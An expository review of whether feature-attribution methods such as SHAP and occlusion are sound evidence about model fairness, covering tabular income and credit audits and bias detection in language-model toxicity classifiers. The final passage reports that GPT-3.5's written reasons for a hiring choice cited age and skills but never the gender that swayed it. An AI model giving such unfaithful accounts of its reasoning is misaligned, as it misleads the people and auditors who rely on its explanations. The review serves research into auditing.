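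### A two-stage decomposition with a significance test

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues added a statistical test for each feature. On the Adult dataset, they applied it to the true-positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the model selects. Equal opportunity compares this rate between groups. Their model averages the probabilities from five classifiers, trained so that high and low earners count equally. The features are age, years of education, weekly working hours and marital status, which is divided into three categories.

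In the first stage, the players are the groups. The value v of a group is its true-positive rate divided by 0.5, the rate a coin toss would achieve. The Shapley value of men is

φ(men) = ½ × ( v(everyone) + v(men) − v(women) )

and the formula for women swaps the two groups. The results were 1.047 for men and 0.565 for women. The difference of 0.482 equals v(men) − v(women), so this stage only restates the ordinary gap on a doubled scale. In ordinary terms the gap is 24 percentage points. The model finds about 84% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women.

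The second stage divides each group's value among the features. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues train the classifier on every subset of the four features, calculate both groups' values each time, and apply the Shapley formula. Age contributes 0.424 to the value for men and −0.006 to the value for women, a difference of 0.430. The differences for the other features are 0.281 for hours, 0.067 for education and −0.296 for marital status. The four differences add up to the gap of 0.482. Age and hours widen the gap, while marital status narrows it.

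The separate figures for each group help in choosing a remedy. Reducing the influence of age would probably make the model miss more high-earning men without helping it find more women. Marital status contributes 0.185 for men and 0.481 for women, so removing it would probably lower the rates for both groups and widen the gap.

The researchers test each feature by dividing its difference by its standard error. The 95% intervals exclude zero for age (0.366 to 0.493), hours (0.217 to 0.344) and marital status (−0.439 to −0.152), but not for education (−0.035 to 0.169). These intervals account for chance in who was in the test set, which had 2,862 high-earning men and 501 high-earning women. They don't include the variation that would come from training the classifiers on a different sample.

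The researchers also applied a correction that equalizes error rates and repeated the analysis. The difference between the groups fell from 0.482 to 0.047, and no feature had a significant effect. Most of the reduction came from worse results for men. The published values imply that, after the correction, the model found about 69% of high-earning men, down from 84%, and 66% of high-earning women, up from 60%.

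### A vote among five allocation rules

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use Shapley's rule and four related rules that game theorists have proposed for sharing a total. The equal surplus rule gives each feature the amount it contributes alone and splits the remainder equally. The consensus rule averages the Shapley and equal surplus results. The solidarity and least-squares rules weight feature sets of different sizes in other ways. They count a feature as a source of unfairness if the difference is significant under at least three of the five rules.

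The table shows the difference between men and women for each feature. A positive number means the feature widens the gap in men's favour, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Rule | Age | Education | Hours | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.430* | 0.067 | 0.281* | −0.296* |
| Equal surplus | 0.817* | −0.152 | 0.218* | −0.402* |
| Consensus | 0.624* | −0.043 | 0.250* | −0.349* |
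| Least-squares | 0.409* | 0.076 | 0.288* | −0.292* |
| Solidarity | 0.131* | 0.042* | 0.087* | −0.019 |

The vote was unanimous for age and hours, and four to one for marital status. Education was significant under only one rule, and its sign depended on the rule, so an auditor who used only Shapley would report that education slightly favours men, while one who used only equal surplus would report the opposite.

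The vote is weaker evidence than five separate studies would be. With two groups, four of the rules are mathematically identical at the first stage and the solidarity rule only halves the difference, so their agreement that the model is unfair adds no evidence. At the second stage, the consensus rule adds no information to the two rules it averages. All five also use the same classifiers and test data, so a mistake in either would affect every vote. The vote does test whether a finding depends on the weight given to different feature sets, and the finding for education does, while those for age and hours do not.

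The statistical significance of education may also depend on how the researchers estimate uncertainty. Under the least-squares rule, their formula gives an interval of −0.025 to 0.178, which includes zero. Resampling the test data 1,000 times instead gives an interval of 0.020 to 0.133, which excludes zero.

### Opposite findings about marital status

On the same dataset, Papanikou and colleagues found that marital status favoured men. Begley and colleagues likewise found that it added to the gap in men's favour. The result of Amri-Jouidel and colleagues is therefore surprising, but their study differs from that of Papanikou and colleagues in many ways:

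- **Features.** Amri-Jouidel and colleagues divided the gap among four features. Papanikou and colleagues also had relationship, occupation, race and sex, among others, and relationship overlaps heavily with marital status.
- **Model.** One team averaged five classifiers, and the other used a random forest.
- **Weighting.** Amri-Jouidel and colleagues gave high earners extra weight in training, a step that Papanikou and colleagues do not describe.
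- **Quantity explained.** Amri-Jouidel and colleagues explained a gap in true-positive rates among all high earners in the test set. Papanikou and colleagues explained a sample of individual predictions.
- **Absent features.** Amri-Jouidel and colleagues retrained the model without them, whereas LIME and SHAP kept the model and substituted other values.

Both findings could be correct. Marital status might raise men's scores more than women's on average and still help a model identify high-earning women it would otherwise miss.

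The results under equal surplus suggest another possible cause. That rule gives every feature the same share of the remainder, so the difference between age (0.817) and marital status (−0.402) comes entirely from the models trained on a single feature. It implies that the true-positive gap in men's favour was 61 percentage points larger with age alone than with marital status alone. Such a large difference is hard to produce unless the models were also given people's sex, because a model given only age makes the same prediction for men and women of the same age.

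The paper's formal definition lets the classifier use sex, although sex is not one of the four features among which the gap is divided. A model that used only sex and age might select many older men and hardly any women. Adding marital status could then help it select high-earning married women, which would make marital status appear to favour women. Part of what the decomposition assigns to age and marital status would then be an effect of sex.

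This remains a conjecture because nobody has changed the differences between the studies one at a time to isolate the cause of the reversal.

### Equal treatment and biases that cancel

Two biases can also offset each other, leaving no gap to decompose. One of the SHAP simulations combines shortened job histories for women, which raise their predicted risk, with missing defaults, which lower it through the brand X score. Average predicted risk is about the same for men and women, but the attribution gaps show both effects. A woman who has never shopped at brand X is harmed by the first error and doesn't benefit from the second.

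The tutorial then adds sex to the model as a diagnostic. The share of the gap attributed to brand X moves to sex, while the share attributed to job history does not change. This shows that brand X was a proxy for an error in the recorded defaults, while the job histories themselves contained errors.

Trying to make a model fairer can create the same pattern. When Begley and colleagues corrected their Adult model for demographic parity, the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other features.

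Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, propose a criterion that such models would fail. A model gives equal treatment if the distribution of Shapley values, which they call the explanation distribution, is the same for both groups. Since a person's Shapley values determine their score, equal treatment guarantees that the distribution of scores is also the same, and therefore demographic parity. But a model can have demographic parity without giving equal treatment. In one of their examples, a model adds two features. In one group the first is usually negative and the second usually positive, and in the other group the signs are reversed. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, but each feature's average attribution differs between the groups by 4 points, in opposite directions for the two features.

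Comparing whole distributions also reveals differences within a single feature that cancel out in an average. If working hours add 0.20 to the scores of half the men, subtract 0.20 from the scores of the other half and don't change any woman's score, the average attribution is zero for both groups. The attribution gap is therefore zero, even though hours affect only men's scores.

To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second classifier, the inspector, to predict each person's group from the Shapley values alone. They measure its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, on new data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the inspector does significantly better, the auditor can explain its predictions to find out which features reveal the group.

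The criterion is stricter than its name suggests. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to everyone's score for each weekly hour above 40 and subtracts 0.01 for each hour below. If men work 44 hours on average and women 36, the average attributions are +0.04 and −0.04, so the inspector can partly tell the groups apart. The model fails the criterion because the groups work different hours, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. Antonio Ferrara, a co-author of the paper, therefore claims too much in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* when he writes that above-chance guesses prove a model treats the groups differently.

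Mougan and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can force a model to prefer members of one group when the other has better prospects. But they also prove that every model that gives equal treatment satisfies demographic parity, so the objection applies to their own criterion, equal treatment, as well.

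## The view that feature importance is poor evidence about fairness

Sceptics argue that an auditor should not judge a model fair because it gives sex little weight, or unfair because it gives sex great weight. A protected attribute can have no importance in a model that produces a large gap between groups, and great importance in a model that produces no gap.

### Two models with misleading importances

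Suppose half the population has the protected attribute A = 1 and half has A = 0. A second feature z, such as home ownership, is a proxy for A. It equals 1 for 80% of people with A = 1 and for 20% of people with A = 0. Model 1 gives each person the score z, and Model 2 gives the score z − 0.6A.

Model 1 never uses A, but its average score is 0.80 in group A = 1 and 0.20 in the other group, a gap of 0.60. Model 2 deducts 0.60 from everyone in group A = 1, which lowers that group's average to 0.20 and eliminates the gap.

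With only two features, the Shapley value of A is

φ(A) = ½ × ( v(A) − v(none) ) + ½ × ( v(A, z) − v(z) )

The result depends on how one fills in the absent feature when calculating v(A) and v(z). Marginal Shapley values draw it from the whole population, while conditional Shapley values draw it only from people with the same value of the present feature, which preserves the correlation between the two features.

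In Model 1, the average score v(none) is 0.50. In the marginal version, v(A) is also 0.50, because the replacement values of z come from everyone. Adding A when z is already present changes nothing either, so both terms are zero and A's attribution gap is 0. In the conditional version, v(A) is 0.80 for group A = 1 and 0.20 for group A = 0, a difference of +0.30 or −0.30 from the average. The second term is still zero, so φ(A) is half the difference, +0.15 or −0.15, and the attribution gap is 0.30.

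In Model 2, the average score is 0.20. In the marginal version, A contributes −0.6 × (A − 0.5) in either order. This contribution is −0.30 for group A = 1 and +0.30 for group A = 0, a gap of −0.60.

In the conditional version, the first term is zero because both groups average 0.20. Among people with z = 1, 80% belong to group A = 1, so v(z) is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. Among people with z = 0, 20% do, so v(z) is 0 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.12. Someone with A = 1 and z = 1 scores 0.40, so φ(A) is ½ × (0.40 − 0.52) = −0.06. Someone with A = 1 and z = 0 scores −0.60, so φ(A) is ½ × (−0.60 + 0.12) = −0.24. The average φ(A) for group A = 1 is therefore 0.8 × (−0.06) + 0.2 × (−0.24) = −0.096. The other group's average is +0.096, so the attribution gap is −0.192.

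| | Model 1: z | Model 2: z − 0.6A |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average score | 0.60 | 0 |
| Attribution gap of A, marginal | 0 | −0.60 |
| Attribution gap of z, marginal | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Attribution gap of A, conditional | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Attribution gap of z, conditional | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Practitioners often average a feature's absolute Shapley values and discard the feature if the result is small, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025). With marginal values, the average for A is 0 in Model 1 and 0.30 in Model 2. Jain and colleagues' version of demographic parity requires this average to be close to zero, so it would pass Model 1, which has the large gap, and fail Model 2, which has none. Conditional values rank the models correctly, with averages of 0.15 for Model 1 and 0.096 for Model 2, but they still give A a substantial role in Model 2.

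Model 2's gap is zero only for average scores. With a threshold of 0.5, it would select 20% of group A = 0 and nobody from group A = 1. But the same mismatch can occur with decisions, even when A and z are unrelated. Suppose half of each group owns a home, and a lender approves the owners in one group and the non-owners in the other. The lender approves half of each group, so the selection-rate gap is zero, but changing A would reverse every decision. The average absolute Shapley value of A is 0.25 in both versions.

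### Cases in real data

Real models resemble Model 1 whenever other features act as proxies for a protected one, as they seem to have done for race in the *FairLint-DL* network. The Apple Card may be another example. In 2019, women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. Gender was not an input to the model, so it could not receive a marginal attribution.

The model that Begley and colleagues corrected for demographic parity is closer to Model 2, because the contributions of sex and relationship offset those of the other features. *FairLint-DL* seems to provide a second case, from a German credit dataset. The tool classed all 200 people in the sample as subject to discrimination by age or sex, although the disparate impact ratio was 0.94, well above the usual legal minimum of 0.8.

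That result is weaker than it looks, because the tool can report discrimination even when a network ignores age and sex. The tool averages a person's predictions over different ages and sexes and calculates the entropy of that average, which is high unless the average is close to 0 or 1. It counts any score above 0.1 as discrimination. A network that gave everyone a 65% chance of good credit would score 0.93 bits, and the reported average score was 0.935. The ratio of 0.94 compares each person's lowest and highest predicted chances as age and sex vary, so it suggests that the network made little use of either.

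### Different meanings of "irrelevant"

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) explain why one importance score cannot serve every fairness criterion. Each criterion requires the protected attribute, A, to be irrelevant, but in a different sense. Demographic parity and equalized odds require statistical irrelevance. Individual fairness, in their version, requires the prediction to stay the same when A alone changes. Counterfactual fairness requires it to stay the same when A changes along with everything that A causes.

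Model 1 satisfies individual fairness in this sense but fails demographic parity. Whether it satisfies counterfactual fairness depends on facts outside the model. It fails if A influences home ownership and passes if the two merely have a common cause. The marginal Shapley value of A is zero in both cases.

Raskutti and colleagues also show when some of these meanings coincide. If A is independent of all the other features, a model that ignores A must have demographic parity. If A is assigned at random, as in an experiment, statistical independence is equivalent to the absence of a causal effect. Neither condition is realistic for sex or race in census or credit data.

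### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about which version of Shapley values is correct. Lundberg and Lee's theory used conditional expectations, but these are hard to compute, so their software approximated them with marginal ones. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that Shapley values should use marginal expectations instead of conditional ones. In their example, two yes-or-no features always have the same value, and the model returns the first. Conditional Shapley values give the second feature +0.25 or −0.25 even though the model ignores it, while marginal values give it zero.

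Their argument is causal. Explaining a program means asking how its output would change if someone altered one input and left the others alone. How the features influence one another in the world doesn't matter, because the inputs are the only direct causes of the output.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for the conditional version. For a linear model with two standardized features, coefficients β₁ and β₂, and correlation ρ,

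φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2) × ( β₂x₁ − β₁x₂ )

If the model ignores the first feature, β₁ is zero, but the feature still receives ρβ₂x₁/2. In Model 1 the correlation is 0.6, and the formula gives the ±0.15 calculated above. Rozenfeld shows that conditional values average the results of two causal assumptions, that the first feature affects the second and that the second affects the first. Both may be false, so Rozenfeld considers the conditional version unsound.

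The marginal version also has a weakness, because it can evaluate the model on people who could not exist, such as a child under 16 with a driver's licence. Rozenfeld treats this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider it serious enough to prefer conditional values. They add that marginal values can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes, as happens in Model 1.

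Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the marginal and conditional versions answer different questions, and they tested each on a task that suited it. They first trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with their average values. Predicted risk fell much further when they used the marginal ranking, because some features high in the conditional ranking had no effect on the model. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40, because the model used some genes but not others that were closely correlated with them.

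They suggest that conditional values could reveal that a model relies on a sensitive feature its developers removed. In a model of mortality trained without body mass index, the index still received a conditional attribution because it correlates with other features. But they acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for a removed one.

In a fairness audit, marginal values are suited to checking for direct discrimination. Conditional values respond to proxies, but they are a poor measure of indirect discrimination. In Model 1, A's conditional attribution gap of 0.30 is half of the score gap, which the auditor can measure without an explanation. The fraction is also arbitrary. If the data contained a second copy of z, A would come before both copies in only a third of the feature orderings, and its attribution gap would fall to 0.20 with no change in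 anyone's score.

Conditional values also make it harder to distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. A third model, with the score 0.2 + 0.6A, uses A and ignores z. Its gap is 0.60, the same as Model 1's. Marginal values assign all of this gap to A, while conditional values assign 0.49 to A and 0.11 to z. An auditor using conditional values would see A's share rise from 0.30 in Model 1 to 0.49 in this model, although Model 1 never uses A and this model uses nothing else.

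*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. If A influences z, A's whole contribution in Model 1 is indirect. This separation is closer to the legal distinction, but the auditor has to know which features cause which, and people can disagree about that when the feature is sex or race.

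### What attributions cannot establish

Even when everyone agrees on the version, an attribution may not show how the model would respond to a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

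Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower one person's prediction, and has only the attributions to go on. A test's sensitivity is how reliably it detects one behaviour, and its specificity is how reliably it recognizes the other. The theorem concerns the worst case across all the models that the user considers possible:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss also achieves this limit. The proof uses two models that behave in opposite ways near the person but give the feature the same attribution. Such pairs exist because the attribution also depends on how the model behaves far from the person, in the reference data.

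In a model with one feature, that feature's SHAP value is the person's prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose the feature is weekly working hours, and the predicted chance of approval rises until 45 hours and then slowly falls. Someone who works 50 hours may still have an above-average chance, so hours receive a positive attribution even though working longer would lower that person's chance.

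The theorem has several conditions that matter for audits:

- The feature must be continuous or take more than a few values. Age, income and working hours qualify, but a yes-or-no column for sex does not.
- The possible models must include functions made of straight pieces with different slopes. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models don't. Random forests predict in steps, so they fall outside the theorem as stated, although they can approximate such functions.
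- The theorem guarantees nothing about the typical model. A method could fail in the worst case and still work on most models that people train.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the last point on small neural networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether one could tell from the attributions which way a feature should change and whether the prediction was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The experiments did not measure fairness, but the researchers name Jain and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues as examples of work using attributions to decide which features to adjust for fairer outcomes.

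They propose changing the input and running the model again. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would identify more than 90% of the cases in which a smoothly varying model is sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms. A column that records sex as one of two values is much easier to test, because one extra run per person, with the value switched, shows exactly how the model's output changes.

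### Correlated features and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different theorem, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete (ranking every pair). If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run may produce one that relies mostly on the second. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so it can't be stable. If the two features are interchangeable, either order is equally likely.

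They conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated. This is true of claims about what a training procedure produces, such as "models trained on these data discriminate through marital status", but not of an audit of one deployed model, because the explanation may describe that model correctly even if its successor would be different. Their solution, averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models, gives a stable account of the procedure but may not fit the model that makes the decisions. They also misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

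*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. These conditions are nearly the opposite of those Bilodeau and colleagues studied. The paper recommends attributions to groups of features instead.

Comparing the groups one feature at a time can also miss a disparity. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that a model can violate demographic parity even if every feature's attributions have the same distribution in both groups. Suppose each of two features adds 0.1 to the score for half the men and half the women and subtracts 0.1 for the rest, and that the two contributions always have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women. Men's scores are then 0.2 above or below the baseline, while every woman's score is at the baseline.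 A threshold 0.15 above the baseline selects half the men and none of the women.

### A simulation by Bank of England staff

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino measured how much correlation between features matters in practice. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, which were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so they knew the true order of importance.

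They trained four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods to each. They then compared the top ten features with the true ranking, and repeated this 500 times. With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, the median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had a negative correlation. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

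The post's test does not separate errors in the explanations from errors in the models, yet the post attributes them to the explanation methods. The test takes the true ranking of features from the weights that generated the data. If a random forest relies on a correlated substitute for an important feature, an explanation that ranks the substitute first is correct about the forest, but the test counts it as a mistake. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the simulation measures whether explanations are true to the data, whereas an auditor of a deployed model needs them to be true to the model.

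The result is still a warning for auditors who want to learn about society from a model's explanation. Occupation can rank above education in an income model without mattering more for people's incomes. Cickovic and Serafino recommend explaining groups of related features together and testing how the output changes when inputs change. They regard conditional and causal Shapley values as impractical for routine use, because conditional values require an estimate of how all the features vary together and causal values require a causal diagram that most projects lack.

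### A survey of 175 articles

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims about how explanations help fairness into seven types, including that explanations help people report unfairness, trace its sources, reduce it or judge it for themselves. Many of the claims did not specify the kind of fairness or how an explanation would bring it about.

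They conclude that low importance of a sensitive feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness. Model 1 shows why it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary because a model may have to use group membership to equalize outcomes between groups that differ in other ways, as Model 2 does. They cite Jain and colleagues as an example of researchers who treated low importance as a guarantee of demographic parity.

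They also question the assumption that using a sensitive feature is wrong. Wealthier students can afford to retake a standardized test and pay for preparation, so the same score may predict different college results for different groups. A model that uses group membership can adjust for this difference, while one that ignores it may underestimate the poorer students. Group membership would have a large attribution in the first model and zero in the second, although the first may be fairer.

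A company can also manipulate explanations of its model to hide unfairness, so the explanations it provides are weak evidence that the model is fair.

The survey's main search dates from September 2022, so it does not cover later experiments such as those by Papanikou and colleagues. But the two models above are enough to establish its central objection, regardless of when the articles appeared.

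### The defenders' reply

Defenders can accept all of these counterexamples and still use explanations to diagnose a gap that the auditor has already measured. The counterexamples show only that we can't infer a model's fairness from a feature's importance. Lundberg originally argued that decomposing a fairness measure could show "which input features may be driving any observed fairness disparities".

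The two models support this reply. An auditor who measures the gap first finds 0.60 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2. The marginal attribution gaps add up to these totals, as the score-gap identity requires. In Model 1, the whole gap comes from z. In Model 2, z contributes +0.60 and A contributes −0.60. The auditor would be misled only if they looked at A alone or skipped the measurement.

The full decomposition can also prevent a harmful correction, because its signed contributions show that A offsets the effect of z in Model 2. Someone who saw only that A was important might delete its term, which would turn Model 2 into Model 1 and raise the gap from 0 to 0.60.

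Deck and colleagues reply that tracing the sources of unfairness involves many of the same assumptions as reporting it. One is the choice between marginal and conditional values. In Model 1, one version attributes the whole gap of 0.60 to z, while the other splits it equally between z and A. An auditor who reports a diagnosis therefore has to state which version produced it.

Nor does a decomposition predict what a correction will achieve, since a retrained model may turn to other proxies, as happened on Adult.

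## Do explanations pick out the biased predictions of language models?

The audits of income and credit models compared explanations with gaps between whole groups. With text, researchers can check explanations one prediction at a time. They measure individual unfairness by how much a prediction changes when only the group named in the text changes, then check whether explanations give the group's name more weight where that unfairness is higher. Wang and colleagues did this for hate-speech detection, where a biased model might call a comment toxic just because it mentions Muslims.

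### Measuring reliance on identity words

The comments came from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, which label each comment as toxic or not. Each selected comment mentioned only one of the groups being compared: Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. Comments with slurs were excluded, since a slur is a fair reason to call a comment toxic.

They trained two small language models (BERT and RoBERTa) as classifiers and asked three chat models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) whether each comment was toxic. They also made versions of each model using standard methods for reducing bias, such as balancing the training data or telling the model not to rely on stereotypes.

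To explain the predictions, they used 16 variants of methods that give every word an attribution. Occlusion removes a word and records how the prediction changes. Gradient methods estimate how the prediction would change if the word's internal representation changed slightly. Attention methods use the model's weights for combining information from different words. The 16 also included KernelSHAP and integrated gradients.

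A comment's reliance score is the attribution of whichever identity word has the largest attribution in absolute terms. If "she" has an attribution of 0.03 and "woman" has −0.12, the score is −0.12. Wang and colleagues then calculated how closely reliance goes with individual unfairness:

fairness correlation = average of | correlation( reliance, individual unfairness ) |

They calculated one correlation for each combination of group and predicted class, such as comments about women that the model classified as toxic, and averaged the absolute values of these correlations. Because positive and negative correlations then can't cancel out, even random attributions would score slightly above zero.

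### Which methods worked

The table shows fairness correlations for comments about race in Civil Comments, using the models without any bias reduction.

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
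| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Input × gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion and the L2-norm variants did well across most models and kinds of bias, while the mean variants of the same methods did much worse. The difference comes from how the variants combine a word's attributions into one score. A language model represents each word as a list of hundreds of numbers, and gradient methods give each number its own attribution. If two attributions are +0.3 and −0.3, their mean is zero, but their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 0.42. The mean therefore works only if the method gets the direction of every contribution right, which Wang and colleagues consider its main weakness.

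Even the methods that did well left much of the variation in individual unfairness unexplained. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of it, and the best result on Qwen3-4B, 0.32, accounts for only 10%. KernelSHAP, the method most similar to those auditors use on tabular data, was practically useless on that model.

An explanation's faithfulness did not predict how well it detected bias. On BERT, DecompX was the most faithful method but had a fairness correlation of 0.40, while attention was much less faithful and reached 0.62. Wang and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests cover every word in a comment, whereas the reliance score uses only identity words. The tests also mask words instead of replacing one group with another.

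### Choosing the fairest model

A developer with several candidate models might want to pick the one whose explanations give identity words the least weight. Wang and colleagues tried this with seven versions of each trained classifier and four of each chat model. They ranked the versions by average absolute reliance on identity words in a validation set of 200 or 500 comments, then compared that ranking with the ranking by individual unfairness on separate test comments.

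No explanation method consistently did as well as simply measuring individual unfairness on the validation set. For Qwen3-4B, that approach ranked all four versions perfectly. It had the advantage of using the same measure as the test, but a developer would have that advantage in practice too.

Wang and colleagues suggest that reducing a model's bias also changes how its attributions behave, so reliance scores from different versions of the model are not comparable. For example, if one version's attributions are twice as large as another's for every word, that version will look more unfair even if both are equally unfair. Within either version, the comments with the highest reliance scores may still be the ones treated most unfairly.

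Neither approach could predict which version would have the smallest gaps between groups in accuracy or error rates. An explanation can track individual unfairness perfectly and still miss these gaps, because the two can move in opposite directions. In one version of BERT, trained on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped, individual unfairness by race fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, but the gap in false positives (harmless comments that the model labels toxic) rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points.

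### Training a model to rely less on identity words

Developers can also add a penalty on reliance to a model's training:

total loss = prediction loss + α × average reliance on identity words

The strength of the penalty, α, sets the balance between accuracy and reliance. Wang and colleagues chose α by measuring both accuracy and unfairness on validation data. When they penalized integrated gradients in BERT, the racial gap in missed toxic comments fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, and accuracy dropped by one point. The gap in false positives rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even with the penalty chosen to minimize that gap.

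Such training might hide a model's bias from explanations without removing it. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test on BERT models that they had trained to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and most L2-norm methods still detected the remaining unfairness about as well as before. Attention did much worse, especially when the training had penalized attention itself. An auditor should therefore avoid the explanation method that the developer used in training. However, the training in this study was not meant to hide bias, so the result may not apply to a developer who hides it deliberately.

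### People and language models as judges

Wang and colleagues also ran a study with six people, who saw explanations for 48 comments and rated how far each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 when they saw absolute occlusion scores, 0.40 with attention and 0.25 with KernelSHAP. The correlation was only 0.12 with the L2 version of input × gradient, which produced the explanations that participants found easiest to understand. The participants never rated bias without an explanation, so the study cannot show that explanations improved their judgment.

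Another option is to ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tested this on 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions about comments on race, using Qwen3-4B itself and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as judges. In one version, the judge answered yes or no. In another, it picked the five words that mattered most, and the researchers flagged the prediction if any was an identity word. For comparison, a simple gradient rule flagged the half of the predictions with the highest reliance.

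| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, verdict | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, verdict | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient rule (L2 norm) | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B labeled few predictions as biased, and those were fairer than average. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the predictions it labeled unbiased still had an average unfairness of 2.35 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for those the gradient rule labeled unbiased.

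Part of the gradient rule's success may have little to do with identity words. When a model is almost certain of its answer, small changes to the text hardly affect the probability, so both the gradient and the effect of a swap are close to zero. The gradient of a probability p is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Flagging the model's least confident predictions might therefore work nearly as well, but Wang and colleagues did not report testing this. They found that raw attributions worked better than normalized ones, which fits this explanation.

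### Is the test circular?

Individual unfairness measures how swapping the identity words changes the prediction, and occlusion measures how removing them changes it. Some correlation between the two is therefore inevitable. In the earlier example, a comment about Muslims had a 0.80 probability of being toxic and an individual unfairness of 0.15. If removing the word "Muslim" lowers the probability to 0.66, the occlusion score is 0.14. Both calculations start from 0.80, so anything that raises this number raises both results.

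An auditor who has a list of identity words and can rerun the model could swap those words instead of using an explanation. This takes one extra run for each group swapped in. Occlusion needs a run for every word, which took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B. Attention needs only one ordinary run, which took 0.11 seconds, and the gradient method took 0.24 seconds, so even gradients save little time over a swap.

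However, circularity cannot explain all the results. Gradients and attention reached correlations of 0.50 and 0.62 on BERT without removing or replacing any words, while KernelSHAP, which removes words, did badly.

Wang and colleagues also calculated reliance from only five pronouns (he, his, him, she and her), while measuring unfairness with a list of 222 words for each gender. The fairness correlations hardly changed, so an explanation may be useful even when the auditor's word list is incomplete. But the five pronouns were also among the words swapped, so the test does not show that explanations can find signs of identity nobody has listed, such as a dialect or the name of a neighbourhood. Auditors would need explanations most for these unlisted signs.

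### Whether models' written reasons mention demographics

Wang and colleagues left out models that reason in writing before they answer, because the attributions went mostly to the model's own reasoning rather than to the comment. An auditor might read that reasoning instead, and researchers have tested whether it mentions the demographic information that changed the answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. The model's explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

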